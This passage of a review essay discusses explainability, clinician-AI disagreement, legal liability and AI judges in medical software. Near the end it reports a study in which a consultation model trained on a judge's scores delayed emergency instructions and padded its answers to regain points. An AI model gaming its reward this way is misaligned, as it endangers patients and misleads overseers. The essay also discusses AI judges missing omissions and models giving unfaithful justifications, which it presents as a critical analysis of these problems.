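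Cinà and colleagues answer the comparison with drugs by pointing to X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because people need to control the ways the machines can fail. AI also fails in peculiar ways: it can treat some groups of patients worse than others, become less reliable when the incoming data change, or rely on a spurious pattern. A hospital system can also deploy it to many patients very quickly. Cinà and colleagues fear that clinicians who can't engage with such software will become "mere executors" of its recommendations, a loss of control that they argue validation alone can't prevent.

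This is a good argument for oversight but a weaker one for any particular explanation, because a doctor gains no control from a heat map she can't interpret. Cinà and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they would let developers choose a technique but require them to justify the choice. They also accept that software for reconstructing images might need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications might need one.

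The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want validation and would use explanations to look for faults across many patients. They disagree about whether a doctor should also get an explanation for the patient she is treating.

### Learning from the model's reasons

One reason to give a doctor an explanation is that she might learn from it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the model recommends another. She finds that the model took account of the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque model, this patient would have received the same treatment, but the doctor would not have learned anything she could use with later patients.

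A clinician who disagrees with an accurate but opaque model faces a dilemma. If she keeps to her own plan, she knowingly chooses what is probably the worse option. If she defers, she acts against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues consider a loss of integrity. She also can't fully explain the decision to the patient, beyond saying that the AI model recommended it.

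According to Lim and colleagues, an explanation helps only if it is practical for a medical practitioner, not just an engineer, to learn the relevant facts about how the model reached its output. A post-hoc explanation qualifies only if it closely matches the model. They don't claim that any current method achieves this for the most accurate models, and they leave open whether one ever will.

They also consider a language model that writes medical justifications for a recommendation without regard to how it was reached. They compare the model to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because the rhetorician could make any decision sound right, the defence gives the patient no reason to believe that a particular decision is right.

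Even a faithful explanation can mislead doctors. Lim and colleagues suggest that an accurate model's reasoning is valuable because it has proved good at predicting. But doctors would have wrongly learned from the accurate pneumonia model that asthma protects patients. In another example, which Lim and colleagues take from Muralidharan and colleagues, a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. Lim and colleagues think the doctor could treat badminton as a sign of an active life and use it to start a conversation about what the patient values. That may be a good conversation, but the doctor would be guessing that the model links badminton to an active life.

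Lim and colleagues claim only that hospitals should weigh the value of transparency against accuracy and speed. Transparency takes time, and in an emergency the delay may do more harm than the transparency does good. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest, in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

### One scan, two readings

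Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, begin with a CT scan that a physician judges normal and an AI system judges abnormal. Some invented numbers show how far validation can settle such a case. Suppose both read 2,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, and 200 of the patients have one. The model is right on 95% of the scans with a clot and 95% of those without. The physician, who is experienced, is right on 90% of each. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 280 scans:

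| | Patient has a clot | Patient has no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a clot, physician doesn't | 19 | 81 |
| Physician reports a clot, model doesn't | 9 | 171 |

The model is right in 190 of the 280 disagreements, or 68%, so a rule of deferring to the more accurate party would have the physician defer to the model. But when only the model reports a clot, as in the case that Pozzi and colleagues describe, the physician is right 81 times out of 100, because clots are uncommon in this group. Following the rule in those cases would mean treating 81 people without a clot in order to treat 19 with one.

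She shouldn't dismiss the alarm either. Pozzi and colleagues put the death rate from an untreated acute clot as high as 30%, so a 19% chance of one justifies a second look. Both conclusions come from validation figures and need no explanation of the model, which supports the view to which Cinà and colleagues are replying. The hospital could print the 19% beside the alarm.

She can't tell from the figure whether this patient is one of the 19, but she could ask the software where it found the clot and look there. If she sees a clot she had missed, she has the evidence herself, and it doesn't matter whether the highlighted area faithfully shows what the network used. If she sees no clot there, she still can't rule one out, because the software may have highlighted the wrong place. So the answer helps her when it leads to something she can check on the scan, but it can't confirm the model's reading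 by itself.

In this example, the doctor and the model are also both wrong on ten scans, and on more if scans that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Pozzi and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call this "false confirmation" because agreement with the model makes a mistaken doctor more certain.

### When the facts don't settle the treatment

Disagreements about treatment are harder, because there may be no correct answer. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a system, PE-TER, that recommends treatments for clots in the lungs. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has one small clot, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Small clots may not always need treatment, blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the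 guidelines allow discretion.

Other philosophers have proposed rules for such cases. Bjerring and Busch hold that, as far as knowledge goes, a doctor should align her view with a superior system's. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that PE-TER lacks information Dr Parker has, including how the patient looks and what the patient fears. Many guidelines instead let the human overrule the system but don't explain when she should. Kempt and Nagel propose calling in another physician whenever the doctor and the system disagree. This takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment.

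Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single procedure suits every disagreement, because disagreements have different causes. Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence or giving the same evidence different weight. Their recommendations may also be aimed at preventing different harms, such as another clot in PE-TER's case and a bleed in Dr Parker's.

Questioning the system could show which of these causes is at work. In the example, PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy", which is an odd comparison for someone with kidney disease and previous bleeding. Dr Parker could remove the previous bleeding from the record and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, she would have reason to suspect that the system gave the bleeding little weight. She would still have to decide how much risk of bleeding is acceptable for this patient, and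 the patient should have a say in that.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which gives PE-TER's advice some weight without following it entirely. This compromise could be sensible, or it could come from the same pull that pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues felt towards a number on the screen, even a bad one. It needs its own medical reason, because a short course may be too little for a patient who needs a full dose, and it adds a needless risk of bleeding for a patient who needs no drug.

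### Answering for a decision

A doctor who is responsible for a decision needs the authority to reject the software's advice, information that could reveal a mistake in it, and time to use that information. A hospital can easily give her the authority without the information or the time. Suppose a ward doctor gets 30 alerts in a shift and needs four minutes to question the model about each one, or two hours in total. If the rota leaves her 20 minutes, she can examine five alerts and has to accept or dismiss the other 25 largely unexamined, although the software's log will show that she could have asked about all 30.

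A right to ask questions can shift blame onto a clinician without giving her control. If a patient is harmed, the hospital and the manufacturer can both point out that she could have asked for an explanation. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* calls explainability "a clinical and ethical imperative" even though explanations may be unstable, misleading or mentally taxing, and it relies on clinicians to mitigate these problems. But the explanation was supposed to help the clinician check the model. If she also has to check the explanation, she is responsible for two tasks instead of one.

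### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) analyses how explanations might redistribute legal liability. It compares two extremes, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its conclusions as precisely as a doctor would.

A doctor who follows a wrong Oracle has a defence, because she had no means of seeing the error and the system's agreement suggests that her conclusion was reasonable. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that she shares the liability with the manufacturer or escapes it. If she rejects a correct Oracle, she bears all of it. Let p be the model's accuracy and s her share of the liability for following wrong advice. Rearranged slightly, their result is that following exposes her to less liability than rejecting whenever

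p > s / (1 + s)

If a doctor would bear half the liability, following the model is safer for her when it is right more than a third of the time. If she would bear a quarter, the threshold falls to 20%. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from lawsuits over what is best for the patient.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice, since the explanation should have let her tell the difference. She can agree every time or examine each case. Wei and colleagues describe her diligence by k and the system's explainability by E, both from 0 to 1, and assume that

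chance of spotting an error = k × p × E

chance of rejecting correct advice = (1 − k) × (1 − p × E)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, every wrong decision leads to a liability of €100,000, and the doctor's diligence is 0.8. Her expected liability per decision is then:

| Situation | Expected liability |
|---|---|
| Oracle: she follows the advice and bears half the liability for errors | €5,000 |
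| Oracle: she rejects the advice | €90,000 |
| AI Colleague: she always agrees | €10,000 |
| AI Colleague: she examines a perfect explanation (E = 1) | €4,600 |
| AI Colleague: she examines a poor explanation (E = 0.5) | €16,300 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that when explanations are good, even a moderately diligent doctor does better by thinking for herself. The result for poor explanations, in the last row, is as important. If courts treated such a system as a Colleague, a conscientious doctor who examined its explanations would face more than three times the liability of one who simply followed an Oracle.

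The formulas are assumptions. The one for spotting errors assumes that a clearer explanation always makes errors easier to spot, but trials have put this in doubt. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, fluent text made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice. The formula also assumes that a more accurate model's errors are easier to spot, although the few errors left in a very accurate model could well be the most convincing ones.

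The Oracle calculation also leaves out the doctor's own reading. In the CT example, when only the model reported a clot, the chance that it was right was 19%, not 95%. With the same €100,000 and an equal split, following the model would cost the doctor €40,500 on average and rejecting it €19,000, if a missed clot and a needless treatment carry the same liability. A doctor who takes her own reading into account therefore has less reason to follow an Oracle than the calculation implies.

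Wei and colleagues observe that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy, because it transfers control and responsibility to the doctor. They see this as a reason for regulators to consider explainability when certifying software. It is also a reason for regulators to check that doctors can use the explanations, since a manufacturer could gain legal protection from a chat window that doctors have no time to use.

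An explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion is an exception. Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer solely liable if a diligent doctor couldn't have detected the mismatch. That makes the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter as well as a technical one. But an injured patient would have to prove the mismatch, and outsiders rarely have the access to the system needed to test for it.

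### What current rules ask of doctors and software

Wei and colleagues use existing liability law to forecast how courts might reason. Doctors are usually liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and courts often compare them with a conscientious average doctor in the same situation. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Under Article 7 of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues note that lawyers could dispute whether this definition covers software that misses a lesion, by arguing that the miss is poor performance rather than a lack of safety.

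Proving a defect is also expensive. A study they cite found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU member states between 2000 and 2016. Patients may find it easier to sue the doctor or the hospital, even when the software was at fault.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14(4)(d), which Pozzi and colleagues quote, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Guidance from the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the Montreal Declaration also calls for humans to make the final decision, though this guidance is not law.

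None of these provisions requires interactive explanation. A button marked "reject" would give a doctor the power that Article 14(4)(d) describes. Cinà and colleagues cite the AI Act as an example of transparency requirements in law, but a developer can be transparent without dialogue by disclosing information in a fixed document. Pozzi and colleagues object that a power to overrule gives no guidance on when to use it. They worry that a doctor could reject good advice simply out of dislike for algorithms.

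### When an AI judge shapes the product

Developers make some decisions about medical software before any doctor can question it. They increasingly use one AI model, an AI judge, to grade another's output against written criteria, because clinicians can't read everything the software writes. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) mention one company whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. They argue that once developers use the judge's scores to choose or train a system, the judge becomes part of the medical intervention, and the resulting change needs its own clinical test.

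Their example is software that drafts a note after a visit and omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. Suppose the developers are comparing two prompts (the written instructions that steer the drafting model). Prompt A leads to this omission in 2% of the relevant notes and prompt B in 6%, but B's notes read better and the judge scores them higher, so the developers choose B. For every 10,000 patients who should have the instruction in their notes, 400 more now lack it than with prompt A, though nobody retrained the model or decided to accept the omissions.

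Judges have particular trouble detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a comparison of eight judge designs. The judges were good at detecting added or altered content, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Adding a criterion for completeness may not be enough. Detection of omissions partly recovered only when the judge checked each fact from the visit against the note.

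A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge agrees with a panel of clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, but passes five unsafe notes and rejects five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none, with the same rate of agreement.

Training on a judge's scores can make matters worse, because the system learns whatever earns points. In one study they describe, a model giving medical consultations delayed the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and regained the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that hadn't been used in training. The study didn't measure harm to patients. The sepsis program of Sukovic and Radanovic also learned from a judge's scores.

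Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing the changed system against the version it would replace, on cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge and shouldn't know which version they are grading or how the judge scored it. Developers should set the success criteria in advance. A minor, easily reversed change might need only this comparison and careful monitoring, while a broad, high-risk change would need a study in the clinic before general use. Using a judge from another company isn't a substitute, because different models can miss the same errors.

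In the United States, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers plan certain changes to AI devices in advance. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the guidance calls for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development, but sets no thresholds for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how a supervising AI should be evaluated, but does not settle what evidence is needed for a change chosen by an AI judge.

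Their requirements are proposals, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. But the gap they want to close is real. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts. A doctor may be able to ask the finished software why it flagged a patient, but she won't learn from its answer that the developers rejected a safer version because an AI judge scored it lower.
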